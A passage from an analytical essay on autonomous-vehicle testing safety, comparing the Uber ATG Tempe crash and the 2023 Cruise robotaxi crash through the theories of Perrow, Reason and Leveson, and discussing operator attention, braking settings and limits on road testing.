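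The braking rules are the best evidence in the table for Perrow's explanation. They interacted so that fixing one did almost nothing, and an engineer who changed them one at a time could have missed the problem. Fixing one of the three main protections, however, would probably have been enough, so a safety manager who compared them would have had a fairly easy job.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash, but research on monitoring gives little reason to expect one person to stay attentive for hours every night. Volvo's braking system does not depend on a person's attention, although it had limits of its own. The strongest evidence in the table is for an attentive operator, which is also the change a company would find hardest to guarantee. This weakens the view that Uber ATG needed only a better operator.

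### Managing the tests better or limiting them

Reason wanted to find and correct weaknesses, while Perrow preferred to restrict the most dangerous systems. A safety manager who followed Reason might have kept the Uber test car on North Mill Avenue at night, but with two operators and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. One who followed Perrow might have kept it off a 45 mph road altogether.

Uber ATG's experience cannot show which approach works better, because the company reorganized its safety management and limited its testing at the same time. If testing went well after December 2018, either change could be the reason.

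The argument for limits is that they work even when nobody has identified the relevant weakness. At 25 mph and with the revised braking limits, the car could have stopped for Herzberg even if nobody had known about the lost tracking history. Macrae's findings support this argument, since a required set of track tests might have kept some weaknesses in new software off public roads.

A test car limited to a quiet loop meets few of the situations it will eventually have to handle, so its developers may learn about them later, when more cars are on the road. Closed-course tests can supply some of the missing experience. Thatcham Research reproduced the Tempe crash with a dummy and a bicycle, but it already knew from the crash which situation to test.

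In practice the choice is less sharp than it is in theory. SAE International's 2015 guidelines for testing prototypes covered graduated road testing, in which a developer moves to more complex areas in stages. This limits public testing, but someone has to decide when a car is ready for the next stage. The NTSB also combined the two ideas in December 2018, when it told the US Department of Transportation that on-road testing by manufacturers "cannot serve to demonstrate safety" and asked for an approach that defined system safety before road trials began.

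A limit on testing may not last if nobody in the company defends it. Uber ATG once required two people in every test car but dropped the requirement when it wanted to run more cars. A company with weak safety management can remove a speed limit in the same way, so Perrow's followers have good reason to care about management too. Those who emphasize management also have reason to care about limits on testing, because a safety manager who is never allowed to reduce the amount of testing has little power over its risks.

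The operator-failure explanation suggests stricter discipline, the remedy with the weakest evidence. Uber ATG had already banned phones and dismissed some of the people it caught using them. More consistent checks might have deterred Vasquez, but checks are a form of supervision, so calling for them means calling for better management.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A crash five years after the one in Tempe is a useful comparison for judging whether human inattention is the main danger in testing automated cars, because nobody was in the car. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet.

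*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the event from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The pedestrian entered a crosswalk against the signal, just after the light turned green for the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan beside it. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car.

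| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software predicts paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software drops its track of her, then classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking now would avoid her |
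| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact by mistake |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

Cruise had designed the car to pull over after certain collisions and reach a "minimal risk condition," in practice a stable stop. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's legs and the software detected abnormal motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

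In both the Cruise and Tempe crashes, the software lost useful information about a person it had already detected. Neither investigation identified a hardware or software failure in the ordinary sense. Koopman attributed the Cruise crash partly to "functional insufficiencies," cases in which a system works as designed but cannot handle the situation.

The Cruise accident fits Perrow's description better than Tempe does. The car pulled over to reduce danger but caused further injury, and it paused for only a twentieth of a second before starting the maneuver. Cruise employees described the scenario with phrases such as "insane hypothetical." The people dealing with the emergency also struggled to understand it. Remote staff in Arizona had seen and heard the collision and the car pulling over, but the first clear message about the dragging reached the company's crisis team in San Francisco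 more than six hours later. A follower of Leveson would point to this delay, since the company had the information and failed to pass it to the people who needed it.

Koopman rejected the idea that the event was too strange to prepare for. He argued that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He wrote that after a collision, the car should wait briefly for remote staff to assess the situation before moving. As in Tempe, a simple precaution could have protected the pedestrian even if no one had predicted the exact sequence of events.

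He also concluded that Cruise had probably removed its human safety drivers too soon. He argued that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed the car before the first impact. The claim about the dragging is much stronger, because stopping after a violent bump is easier than watching for hours for something that rarely happens. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after hitting Herzberg, and the Cruise car did not set off again until 1.8 seconds after its impact, so even a poor supervisor might have stopped it in time. Preventing the first impact would have required noticing trouble developing in the next lane, which takes the kind of attention that failed in Tempe.

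The Cruise crash also shows that a crash can happen despite limits on testing. The car never exceeded 19.1 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit, and Cruise had the permits California required. The state had asked the company to reduce its operations that August, after a collision with a fire truck. Having fewer cars on the road reduces the chances of a crash, but each remaining car still had the same instructions about pulling over.

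Koopman's account is limited because it relies on partly redacted reports, whose investigators interviewed only available employees and contractors. He advised readers to assume that the reports presented Cruise as favorably as possible. Such a bias makes the failures Cruise admitted more credible, but Koopman's claims about what a safety driver would have done are still judgments about events that did not happen.

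### What supervised robotaxis could add

Companies still use human supervisors. Tesla, for example, told Arizona in 2025 that it would use them. But the state does not ask for a plan to manage inattentive operators, so a filing like Tesla's reveals little about how well supervisors watch the road.

A developer with cabin cameras could use its recordings to calculate how often supervisors were looking away when the software made a serious mistake, and compare that with how often they looked away in general. This comparison would be more useful than crash totals from supervised fleets, which would not settle the question because a low total could reflect good software, attentive supervisors or easy roads.

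If supervisors looked away about as often during the software's mistakes as they did overall, they would be acting as a largely independent safeguard. If they looked away much more often during those mistakes, they would provide less protection than their overall attention suggested. Researchers would also need to repeat this comparison as the software improved, because research on complacency predicts that people will watch less closely as failures become rarer.
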